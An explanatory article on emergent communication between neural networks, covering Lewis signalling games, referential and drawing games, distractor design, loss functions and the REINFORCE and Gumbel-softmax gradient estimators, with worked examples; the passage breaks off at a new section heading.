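# Emergent Communication on a Shared Canvas: Referential Games and Agents That Learn to Draw

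## Signalling games and learning networks

In a drawing game between two neural networks (programs that learn from examples), the sender sees a photograph and draws a few lines on a blank canvas, and the receiver must pick which of several photographs the drawing stands for. *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its version with a rooster. The sender sketches the bird's head, body and crown, and the receiver chooses among photos of a rooster, a bird, a cup, a rabbit and a sheep. If the receiver picks the rooster, both networks gain; otherwise both lose. Over many rounds the drawing gets simpler until little more than the crown remains, and the receiver still finds the rooster.

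Researchers call this a referential game. The photo to find is the target, the other candidates are distractors, and the canvas is the channel, which carries the message. Nobody tells the two networks which lines should stand for which animal, so they have to settle on a protocol, a pairing of meanings with messages, by playing. The study of codes that arise this way is called emergent communication, and its basic model comes from philosophy.

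### Lewis's game

People could not have first agreed on the meanings of words at a meeting, because they would already have needed a language to hold it. Bertrand Russell made fun of the idea of a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis proposed a theory of how words could get agreed meanings without such a meeting, which includes a small game for two players.

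His best-known example is the lantern code of the American Revolution, which *Communication and Representation* (2020) retells. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see what the British army is doing. Paul Revere cannot, but he is the one who can raise the alarm. The sexton hangs one lantern if the army is coming by land, two if it is coming by sea, and none if it is not coming. The game therefore has three states of the world, three signals and three acts open to Revere. The two men have what game theorists call common interest, because both want to defeat the British and agree on the best act in each state.

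The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the general form of the game. Chance picks one of N states. The sender's strategy assigns a signal to every state, and the receiver's strategy assigns an act to every signal. The signals have no meaning at the start. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver does it and 0 otherwise.

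A pair of strategies is an equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The game has several sorts, and with three states they look like this in Skyrms's examples:

| State | Signalling system | Pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | signal 3, act 1 | signal 1, act 3 | signal 3, act 1 |
| 2 | signal 2, act 2 | signal 1, act 3 | signal 1, act 3 |
| 3 | signal 1, act 3 | signal 1, act 3 | signal 1, act 3 |
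| Success if all states are equally likely | 3 in 3 | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |

In a signalling system, every state has its own signal and every signal leads to the right act. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender uses the same signal in every state, and the receiver ignores it and chooses the act that suits the most likely state. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver would ignore a varied signal and a constant signal gives the receiver no information about the state.

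Learners do get stuck in partial pooling, where the sender uses signal 1 for both state 2 and state 3 and never uses signal 2. If the sender alone switches to signal 2 in state 2, the receiver answers with act 3, so the round fails as before. If the receiver alone switches to answering signal 2 with act 2, nothing changes, because the sender never sends that signal. Both would have to change at once to do better. Skyrms adds that signalling systems are the only strict equilibria of this game, which means that any player who departs from one alone does worse. In pooling and partial pooling, a player can drift to some other rule without doing worse.

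Swapping the names of the signals in both players' rules for the signalling system in the table leaves the pay-off unchanged. Revere's code, for example, would have worked just as well with two lanterns for land and one for sea. The sender can match three signals to three states in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and for each of them the receiver has exactly one rule that decodes it. Each player has 27 possible rules, so there are 729 pairs, of which 6 are perfect. With N states and N signals there are N! signalling systems (N × (N−1) × … × 1): 2 for two states, 40,320 for eight, and more than 3.6 million for ten. They all have the same pay-off, so nothing in the game favours one code over another.

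A simulation of the game in NetLogo, a programming environment for models of this kind, includes the remark that a signal for an attack by boat need not look like a boat. This is true of lanterns, but if the sexton had a pencil, one code would stand out, because he could draw a boat and hope that Revere recognised it. A sign that works by looking like its object is iconic, and one that works only through a shared habit is symbolic. The pencil does not change the pay-offs of Lewis's game, but it is no longer obvious that all the codes are equally easy to reach.

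### Convention

Lewis first defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity in the behaviour of a group that repeatedly faces the same situation, where everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided that the others do. One of his examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. They could have settled on the person called, or the older of the two, ringing back instead. The habit lasted because each person expected the other to follow it.

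Lewis's fuller definition adds two requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There must be another regularity that would have served the same purpose, which makes the convention arbitrary. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account and the work that followed it as arguably the received view in philosophy.

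Both additions have had critics. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that they still speak it by convention. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, held that arbitrariness comes in degrees, which depend partly on how likely a given solution was to arise. This view is more useful for drawing games. Drawing a rooster's crown to mean "rooster" is less arbitrary than using two lanterns to mean "by sea", but agents might have settled on the beak or the tail instead.

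When researchers speak of conventions between neural networks, they mean stable pairings of signals and meanings that serve both networks and could have been different. This is a weaker sense of convention than Lewis's, because the networks have no common knowledge in his sense and probably do not expect anything of each other. Skyrms's work made the weaker sense accepted. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts, he kept Lewis's game but replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple kinds of learning.

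### Codes that nobody chose

*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) tests whether very simple players that learn only from reward arrive at a signalling system. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws at random from the relevant urn. If the act fits the state, each returns the ball and adds another of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely next time. Otherwise, they just return the balls.

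With two states and two signals, every run of the urn model reached a signalling system. With three of each, 9.6% of runs were still failing after a million plays. These runs had learned partial pooling, with a success rate near 2/3, where chance gives 1/3. The share of failed runs rose to 21.9% with four states and 59.4% with eight. Failure was also more common when the states were not equally likely. When one state came up 80% of the time, none of 100 runs reached a signalling system.

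The learning rule matters as much as the game, though. When Barrett also removed a ball after each failure, the share of successful four-state runs rose from 78.1% to 99.2%, but the same penalty made results worse with eight states. Having more signals than states also helped. Three-state runs failed 12% of the time with three signals, while none of 200 runs failed with five. People learn better than urn models but seem to have similar trouble. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups quickly gave meanings to signals in the two-state game, but did so less reliably when there were three states or when the states were not equally likely.

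Meanwhile Luc Steels, a researcher in artificial intelligence, had moved from pairs to whole populations. His language games, which began in 1995, take their name from Wittgenstein, whose example was a builder asking an assistant for stones. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) describes a typical round. Two agents from the population meet, one as speaker and one as hearer, and the speaker tries to refer to something in a scene that both perceive. Agents can invent words and adopt each other's. Afterwards both strengthen the words that worked and weaken those that failed. A shared vocabulary spreads through the population although agents only interact in pairs.

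Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, think that between Lewis and the computer models, the field came to treat a message as a packet of content and lost sight of Lewis's concern with how people get each other to act. Lewis's book uses "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms's 2010 book uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times. The researchers also complain that most models use bare labels with no sensory form as signals. A drawing is an exception, since it has a visible form before it has a meaning.

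*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) brought signalling games to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and replaced the numbered states with photographs. The paper presents its game as a variation of Lewis's. The sender receives two photos, is told which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver then picks a photo, and both get 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise.

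### How the networks learn

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might take the colour values of a photograph's pixels and produce a score for each candidate. It does this by multiplying and adding in successive layers, and the numbers it multiplies by are called its parameters. A network may have millions of parameters, which are random before training, so its output is meaningless at first.

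Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a single number that is high when the network does badly. Calculus gives the gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. Qiu and colleagues did this 30,000 times, using 64 games each time.

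When the message is a symbol from a list, the sender can't be trained by following a gradient back from the receiver's answer, because a slight change to a parameter either leaves the symbol the same or switches it to a different one. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. In this branch of machine learning, an agent tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring reward, a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. The sender picks a symbol at random according to its current preferences, and if the game ends in reward, the update makes that choice more probable. Barrett's urns do the same thing with balls. Lazaridou and colleagues use the negative of the average reward as their loss, so lowering the loss means winning more games. They give the networks no other feedback.

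The receiver also has to compare unlike things, such as a few lines and a photograph. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the item in a common space, where training moves things that belong together closer to each other. It then measures similarity with a dot product, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the drawing has the embedding (2, 1), the rooster photo (1, 0), the rabbit (0, 1) and the cup (−1, 2). The dot products are 2, 1 and 0. To turn these into probabilities, the receiver raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives about 67% for the rooster, 24% for the rabbit and 9% for the cup. Real embeddings are longer, and those of Lazaridou and colleagues have 50 entries.

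Few of these agents start with all their parameters random. Lazaridou and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both use VGG, a network pretrained to name the objects in photographs. In the symbol game VGG was frozen, meaning its parameters stayed fixed, and only the layers after it learned from play. Lazaridou and colleagues call their agents blank slates, which is fair for the code but less so for vision, because VGG learned from photographs that people had labelled and so brings human categories into the game.

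"Emergent" mainly describes the pairing of messages with meanings, which no designer decides. The designer does choose the images, the channel and the reward, and the reward can strongly influence the messages. Qiu and colleagues multiply it by 0.85 for every extra step of drawing, which favours short drawings. In the number game of *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a guess receives a higher reward the closer it is to the right number. With drawings, even the pairing is partly set before the game starts. Qiu and colleagues first trained their sender on Sketchy, a collection of photographs paired with sketches by people, so its earliest drawings already followed the outlines of things. Its drawings of rabbits began to emphasise the long ears only once it played the game.

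## How a referential game is set up

Lewis's game has a short, fixed list of states. A referential game with photographs instead draws a few images from a large pool each round, and the receiver chooses among them. The designer decides which images appear together, which players see them and how many messages the players may exchange, and each decision changes what a message needs to contain.

### One round

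*Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou et al., 2018) gives a definition that fits most versions of the game. The program samples a target t and K − 1 distractors, all different from t, from a pool of objects. These K objects form the candidate set C. The sender turns what it sees into a message m, and the receiver uses m to choose an object t′ from C. Both players get 1 if t′ = t and 0 otherwise. Because K includes the target, a game with 99 distractors has K = 100, and a receiver that guesses at random has a 1% chance of winning a round.

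Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Learning to Draw*, play the game on a canvas with those numbers. In their basic version, a round goes like this:

1. The program picks a target and 99 distractors at random from a pool of photographs.
2. The sender sees the target and nothing else. It draws 20 straight black lines on a white canvas.
3. The receiver sees the drawing and all 100 photographs, with no mark on the target.
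4. The receiver gives every photograph a score and picks the one with the highest.
5. The program checks the pick. During training, it also uses the scores to adjust both networks.

In versions where the sender also sees the distractors, the program has to shuffle the candidates before showing them to the receiver. If both players saw them in the same order, they could win every round with a code for the target's position, such as "the fourth one", that has nothing to do with what the photograph shows.

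### Scores and losses

If z is the embedding of the message and u_i that of candidate i, the candidate's score is the dot product x_i = z · u_i. The step from scores to probabilities is called softmax:

p_i = e^(x_i) / (e^(x_1) + e^(x_2) + … + e^(x_K))

The earlier example with the rooster, the rabbit and the cup used this formula. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_t, the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the target. The margin loss, which Mihai and Hare use, adds up max(0, 1 − x_t + x_j) over all distractors j. In that example, the losses depend on which photograph was the target:

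| Target | Score | Probability | Cross-entropy loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooster | 2 | 67% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 24% | 1.41 | 2 |
| Cup | 0 | 9% | 2.41 | 5 |

When the rooster is the target, the margin loss is zero because the rooster's score is at least 1 higher than each distractor's, so the networks learn nothing from this round. The cross-entropy loss is 0.41, so training with it would keep widening the gap. If the cup were the target, the rooster would add 3 to the margin loss and the rabbit would add 2. Mihai and Hare chose the margin loss because it should push the distractors' embeddings away from the drawing's, but their tests suggested that cross-entropy could work as well.

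Both losses require telling the receiver which candidate was right, but some games give the players only the reward. In the 2018 game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the reward multiplies the learning signal, so the players learn nothing from a lost round except through a separate term that keeps them trying new messages and choices.

Sharing photographs across rounds reduces the computation needed for large candidate sets. Mihai and Hare run 100 rounds at once with the same 100 photographs. Each photograph is the target for one drawing and a distractor for the other 99, so comparing every drawing with every photograph gives 10,000 scores.

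### The two-photo game of 2016

Later studies mostly modify the game that Lazaridou and colleagues published in 2016. An earlier pilot, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (May 2016), found that two networks could learn to win such a game with a code that need not follow the meanings of human words. The full study therefore tested whether the networks would reliably learn to communicate and whether their symbols would match human concepts.

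The images show 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, which fall into 20 broader categories. For each round, the program samples two concepts and one photograph of each. Each photograph is represented by either the 1,000 final class scores of the pretrained network VGG or the 4,096 numbers in the layer before them. The vocabulary has 10 or 100 symbols.

There are two kinds of sender, and both see the distractor as well as the target. The "agnostic" sender puts the two embeddings side by side and learns freely how to get from them to a symbol. The "informed" sender compares the embeddings entry by entry, which gives it a head start in finding what sets the two photographs apart. These are the results after 50,000 training games, with VGG's class scores as input:

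| Sender | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success rate (chance 50%) | Purity | Purity above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27 points |
| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% | 18 points |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 points |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99% | 20% | 15 points |

Purity measures how well the symbols match the 20 categories. The researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most for them, then calculated the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. Small groups look fairly pure even when the grouping is random, so the last column is the better guide. By that measure, the informed sender's symbols were closer to human categories, but even its best score is far from what a vocabulary of nouns would score.

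To bring the code closer to English, the researchers made the sender alternate between playing the game and naming photographs with 100 ordinary labels. The sender still won, used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%. When the target belonged to one of the labelled classes, the sender produced the right label 47% of the time (chance 1%). The researchers then trained the players on a different set of photographs, few of which showed anything from the 100 classes, and asked people to take the receiver's place. Each person saw two pictures and the sender's word, and people chose the right picture in 68% of cases (chance 50%). For example, all ten people who saw the word "dolphin" with a pair of pictures that included open sea chose the sea.

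Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols captured general properties of objects rather than low-level visual ones, but a later test counts against this. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) recounts that Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni had the same networks, trained on photographs, play with images of random noise. The networks still communicated successfully even though the images contained no objects, so at least part of the code must have referred to something like brightness or texture.

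The 2018 game instead has five candidates, shows the sender only the target, and allows messages of up to ten symbols. In one of its two experiments, the agents also learned visual features from raw pixels, without a pretrained network.

### How much a message has to carry

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the candidates, so it takes log2 K bits to single out one of K equally likely candidates: 1 bit for two, 3.3 bits for ten and 6.6 bits for a hundred. No sender can win every round with fewer bits. If the sender has only M different messages, the receiver can pick at most M of the candidates in any given set, so the success rate cannot exceed M/K.

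A drawing has plenty of room for this. Mihai and Hare's sender sets 80 numbers, four for each line, to convey 6.6 bits.

This minimum is enough only if the sender sees the distractors. A sender that sees only the target needs a message that will work against whatever distractors turn up. Suppose it has two symbols and uses each for half of all photographs. With two candidates, the target and the distractor get different symbols half of the time, and the receiver can pick the target. The other half of the time the receiver has to guess, so the success rate is 75%. The agnostic senders of 2016 reached 99% with two symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues describe those symbols as a noisy split between living and non-living things, but fixed labels could not have won so often. The senders must have been taking the distractor into account when they chose a symbol.

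The 2018 game shows what happens when the sender has no such view. With messages of at most two symbols, the agents used 31 different messages for 363 concepts, about 12 concepts to a message, and still won 92.0% of rounds (chance 20%). This is close to the best that such a code allows. If the 363 concepts are spread evenly over 31 messages, and the receiver guesses among the candidates that fit the message, the success rate with five candidates is about 94%. The same code would do very differently in other games:

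| Candidates (K) | Chance | Bits needed | Success rate of the 31-message code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.3 | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3 | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 6.6 | 30% |

With 100 candidates, about three of the distractors share the target's message. The code is equally vague in every row, but it would look nearly perfect in the first and poor in the last, so success rates at different K are not comparable.

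Real agents show the same pattern. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) found that the same agents' success rate fell from 96.9% with one randomly chosen distractor to 80.2% with nine. If each distractor independently added the same risk of error, the rate with nine would be 75%. The drop was probably smaller because errors cluster on targets that the sender describes badly regardless of the distractors.

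A small K can also understate large differences between agents. Dessì and colleagues trained one pair of networks with a single distractor and another with 127, then tested both on kinds of object that neither pair had seen in training. The pairs scored 87.2% and 99.4% respectively with two candidates, but 7.4% and 72.0% with 128 candidates, where chance is 0.8%.

Counting the bits of information the receiver gains about the target allows a rough comparison across games. If the receiver picks the target from K candidates with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over the distractors, it gains log2 K + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(K − 1)) bits. A perfect score in the two-photo game is 1 bit. The main model of Dessì and colleagues was right only 81.5% of the time, but with 128 candidates that is about 5 bits.

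### Which distractors

The bit count assumes that all candidates are equally easy to tell apart, but telling a giraffe from a fire hydrant takes a much cruder message than telling it from another giraffe. Levy and colleagues built four versions of their game around this difference, using photographs of everyday scenes and messages of six symbols. With ten candidates, the success rates were as follows (chance 10%):

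| Distractors | Example for a giraffe | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a fire hydrant | 80.2% |
| Each from a different category, though scenes may overlap | a zebra standing next to a giraffe | 78.4% |
| Same broad group | a cow | 77.4% |
| Same category | another giraffe | 70.5% |

Levy and colleagues expected harder games to push the code towards human language, but the results did not follow the order of difficulty. Agents used the smallest share of the available vocabulary, 56%, in the same-category game, and 73% in the same-group game. Machine translations of the messages into English came closest to human captions in the different-category game, which was among the easier ones. Each game was run five times and results varied widely between some runs, so the order of the middle cases is uncertain.

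*Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023) reports a similar split for a sender that learns to describe images in English. Harder distractors made its language more fluent and its nouns more accurate, but did not consistently raise its success rate against easy ones. The extra pressure may also have no effect if the channel is too narrow. In *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021), going from two distractors to eight did not make the messages more informative when the vocabulary had four symbols, but it did in some conditions with eight or twelve.

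In everyday scenes, a goat is more likely to stand near a sheep than near an eggplant, so realistic distractors are not random. When Lazaridou and colleagues drew distractors according to how often things appear together in image captions, training took longer. Concepts that shared a message tended to be alike when distractors were random, but much less so when they were realistic, because the agents then had to tell a sheep from a goat and could use one message for things that rarely appear together.

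Realistic distractors also created a shortcut. Soon after training began, the agents won up to 40% of rounds by picking at random among the candidates that fit the topic, although chance with five candidates is 20%. A success rate above 1/K, where K is the number of candidates, therefore doesn't show that a message identifies the target. Levy and colleagues used a better check by running the game with random messages, which gave success rates of 13.6% with ten candidates and 54.3% with two.

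### The same photograph or another of its kind

If the sender and receiver see identical images, they can win by matching details that no person would use. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the players different photographs of the same two things. The sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The informed sender still won every round, and the researchers report a small rise in purity. However, of the four settings they ran with both identical and different photographs, purity above chance rose by 2 points in one and fell in the other three.

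Mihai and Hare use the same idea in one version of their drawing game. Every candidate belongs to a different class, and the receiver's target is a different photograph from the same class as the one the sender drew. They meant this to encourage the sender to draw the class rather than a particular photograph.

Choosing photographs by class requires someone to label them. Dessì and colleagues instead gave each player its own altered copy of the target, made by random cropping, colour changes and blurring. They trained both networks from scratch on 1.3 million photographs, with 127 distractors and a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols, and then repeated the noise test:

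| Training, with separate vision networks | New photographs | New kinds of object | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Altered copies | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

Random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time in every test. The pair with identical copies did better on photographs but could also communicate about noise, so its success came at least partly from low-level detail. A high success rate can therefore come from a code that is useless outside the game. The pair with altered copies failed completely on noise, as expected if its symbols refer to what photographs show. Some of its symbols fitted descriptions such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, for which English has no single word.

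### The match with contrastive learning

Dessì and colleagues took the idea of altered copies from contrastive learning, a way of training vision networks without human labels. SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, makes two altered copies of every image in a batch. A network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images. The loss is essentially the receiver's cross-entropy loss, with one copy as the message, the other as the target, and the rest of the batch as the distractors.

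SimCLR passes its two copies through the same network, whereas a sender and a receiver can be separate networks. The two sides in SimCLR also do the same job, unlike a sender and a receiver, and they exchange long lists of continuous numbers instead of a single symbol.

Dessì and colleagues tested the practical consequences of this match in both directions. They first had SimCLR play the game, using the position of the largest number in its list as a "symbol". With 128 candidates, it picked the right image 56.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for networks trained on the game. They then trained a simple classifier on top of the sender's vision network to recognize ordinary images. It named the object in 59.0% of test photographs, close to SimCLR's 60.6% but below the 76.5% reached by a network trained on human labels.

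Training on the game worked best with many distractors, as contrastive learning works best with very large batches. Dessì and colleagues varied the number of distractors in training and always tested with 128 candidates. The success rate was 7.3% after training with one distractor, 63.2% with 31, 76.1% with 63 and 81.5% with 127.

A drawing game fits the same scheme, since the receiver also scores an embedding of the message against embeddings of photographs. The difference is the channel, which is narrower than SimCLR's lists but much wider than a single symbol.

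### Whether the sender sees the distractors

A sender that knows the alternatives can limit its message to what sets the target apart. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), the sender scores each symbol by how well it fits the target minus, roughly, how well it fits the best-fitting distractor. Suppose the target is an orange and the only distractor is a ball. One symbol has a fit of 3 with both, and another has a fit of 2 with the orange and 0 with the ball. The sender uses the second symbol because its net score is 2 and the first symbol's is 0, even though the first fits the orange better.

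When the researchers let the sender consider only the fit with the target, the success rate with ten candidates fell from 97.4% to 38.1% on photographs of celebrities and from 96.5% to 9.7%, which is chance level, on everyday scenes. But the sender of Dessì and colleagues does well against 127 distractors while seeing only the target. When they trained the informed sender of 2016 with that many distractors, it reached only 31.2%, although it saw them all. These systems differ in many other ways, but how a network learns to use its view of the distractors seems to matter more than whether it has one.

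Showing the sender the distractors has a clearer effect on the form of its messages. In *Emergence of Writing Systems Through Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Verma and Dhar (2020) had a sender make brushstrokes for small photographs in ten classes, with three candidates per game. They averaged all the drawings for each class and measured the sharpness of the average, which is higher when the sender draws a class the same way each time. The sender that saw only the target scored 0.019. The sender that also saw the distractors scored 0.007 per class, but 0.015 when they averaged separately for each combination of target and distractors, so its marks for a class depended on the distractors. That sender also learned faster, but its marks are a less promising start for a vocabulary, because a newcomer cannot learn what a mark means without knowing which distractors the sender saw.

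### Rebuilding the target, taking turns and swapping roles

In a reconstruction game, the receiver tries to copy what the sender saw as closely as possible, instead of choosing from candidates. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) reports that choosing the target leads to more compositional codes, meaning that parts of a message stand for parts of the meaning. Reconstruction leads to codes that hold more detail, because the receiver needs all of it to make the copy. The researchers suggest that choosing among candidates draws attention to the attributes that distinguish them.

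Receivers still usually pick out an item rather than reconstruct one. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) lists 34 main studies, chosen mostly for their work on compositional codes. By its classification, 19 use a referential game with a single message, nine use reconstruction and one uses both. Two allow several messages in a referential game, and three place the agents in a simulated environment with some other task. The number of distractors ranges from thousands down to none, in which case the receiver sees one item and decides whether it is the one the sender meant. Just over half of the studies give the agents objects as ready-made lists of attributes, so the agents never have to work out those attributes from pixels.

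*Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017) describes a game with longer exchanges. The sender saw a photograph of a mammal, and the receiver saw short written descriptions of 60 mammals, so the players could not win by comparing pixels. Each message was a string of ones and zeros, 32 of them in the standard version. The receiver could reply with a string of its own or stop and choose a mammal, and the program ended the exchange after ten turns.

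In six runs, the receiver chose the right mammal on average 86.0% of the time (chance 1.7%). The right mammal was among its top six choices 96.6% of the time (chance 10%). For ten mammals that neither player had encountered in training, the right one was among the receiver's top seven of 70 choices up to 45% of the time (chance 10%). Longer messages helped with these new mammals but made no difference with familiar ones. Training the sender mattered, since performance was much worse when the researchers kept its parameters at their random starting values and trained only the receiver.

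The exchanges also became longer when the mammal was harder to recognise. Evtimova and colleagues measured difficulty with a separate image classifier, and the correlation between its score for a mammal and the length of the exchange was −0.81. The receiver gradually gave less probability to similar but wrong animals and tended to stop when its probabilities had settled, although nobody had tied the decision to stop to its confidence. The extra turns probably gave the networks time to work out which details to send and how to read them, since one message had room for 32 bits and 60 candidates need only 5.9. A canvas on which the sender adds a few strokes at a time gives the receiver a similar chance to stop early.

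Players can also build up a history by playing again with the same pictures. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a repeated game in which every image is the target once in each block of rounds. Both players see the earlier messages and guesses, so a later message can rely on what worked before.

A network can keep one role or alternate between sending and receiving. Toquebiau and colleagues compared the two in populations of ten, using the celebrity photographs with ten candidates (chance 10%). When agents swapped roles, they succeeded 97.4% of the time, and two agents used the same symbol for the same scene 82.7% of the time. When half of the agents always sent and the other half always received, the success rate was 88.5%, but agreement on symbols was only 13.8%. The receivers had learned each sender's private code. Agents that swap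 roles have a reason to adopt the symbols they receive, because they will later need others to understand their own messages.

The agents that swapped roles were also trained to imitate the messages they received, but this explains only part of the gap. Without imitation training their agreement was still 68.4%, and adding it to the population with fixed roles raised agreement there only to 18.9%. In Mihai and Hare's drawing game the roles are fixed, so the sender never has to use another agent's drawing to pick a photograph.

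## Messages made of symbols: how agents learn them and what they mean

The sender has to learn which messages help the receiver. When a message consists of continuous numbers, backpropagation can carry the gradient of the receiver's loss through the message to the sender's parameters. Discrete symbols block this gradient because they cannot change gradually, but the probabilities from which the program samples them can.

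The average loss over all possible draws therefore has a slope. If π(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m, and f(m) is the loss that follows, then the average loss and its gradient (written ∇) are

L = Σ π(m) f(m)

∇L = Σ f(m) ∇π(m)

Computing the gradient exactly would require playing the same round once with every possible message. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which makes 10^56 messages of full length. Programs therefore estimate the gradient from the messages the sender actually sends, usually with REINFORCE or Gumbel-softmax.

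### REINFORCE

REINFORCE dates from 1992 and rests on the identity ∇π(m) = π(m) ∇ln π(m). With this, the gradient becomes

∇L = Σ π(m) f(m) ∇ln π(m)

which is the average of f(m) ∇ln π(m) over the messages that the sender itself would send. The program can let the sender send one message, note the loss, and use f(m) ∇ln π(m) as its estimate. It never needs to know how the receiver arrived at its answer.

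Suppose a sender has two symbols, A and B, and uses each half of the time. Its only parameter, θ, makes A more likely as it rises. The loss is 4 after A and 5 after B, so the sender should favour A. At this point ∇ln π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which gives these estimates:

| Symbol drawn | Loss | Estimate | Estimate after subtracting 4.5 from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +2.00 | −0.25 |
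| B | 5 | −2.50 | −0.25 |
| Average | 4.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The true gradient is −0.25, so raising θ lowers the loss. REINFORCE is right on average, but half of the single estimates have the wrong sign and all of them are at least eight times too large. The last column shows the usual remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, typically a running average of recent losses. This doesn't change the average estimate, because ∇ln π averages to zero. In this tiny example it removes all the noise, but with thousands of messages much of it remains.

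Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample, so large vocabularies are particularly hard. Havrylov and Titov add that the receiver is learning too, so the same message can lead to a different loss later in training.

### Gumbel-softmax

Jang and colleagues start from a way of sampling symbols that separates chance from the sender's parameters. For each symbol i, the program samples a uniform random number u_i between 0 and 1 and computes g_i = −ln(−ln u_i). It then picks the symbol with the largest value of ln π_i + g_i, where π_i is the sender's probability for symbol i. Symbols picked this way follow the probabilities π exactly, and all the randomness is in g, which does not depend on the sender.

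Picking the largest value still blocks the gradient, so the method replaces it with a softmax:

y_i = e^((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^((ln π_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result comes to a pure symbol. Here is one draw with three symbols:

| Symbol | π | u | g | ln π + g | y at τ = 5 | y at τ = 1 | y at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
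| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −1.24 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Symbol 2 gets the largest weight in this draw, although symbol 1 was more likely. The blend y changes smoothly when the sender's probabilities change, so the program can backpropagate through it. At a low temperature the blend is almost a real symbol, but the gradients vary a lot from draw to draw. At a high temperature the gradients vary less, but the blend doesn't resemble any one symbol. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

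In a communication game, agents can exploit blends, because three fractions can carry far more information than one symbol out of three. When Havrylov and Titov trained agents on blends and then tested them with real symbols, the success rate dropped by up to 20%. The straight-through version avoids this because the receiver sees only real symbols, in both training and testing. At τ = 1, the receiver in the example gets symbol 2, written as (0, 1, 0), but the program computes the gradient as if the receiver had got (0.20, 0.66, 0.14).

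These estimates are biased, meaning that even the average of many of them is not quite the true gradient. Havrylov and Titov checked how much this mattered by moving the parameters slightly in the estimated direction, then slightly in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses. After 400 updates, the estimate was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99% of the time, so small updates based on it would almost always still reduce the loss.

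### Which works better

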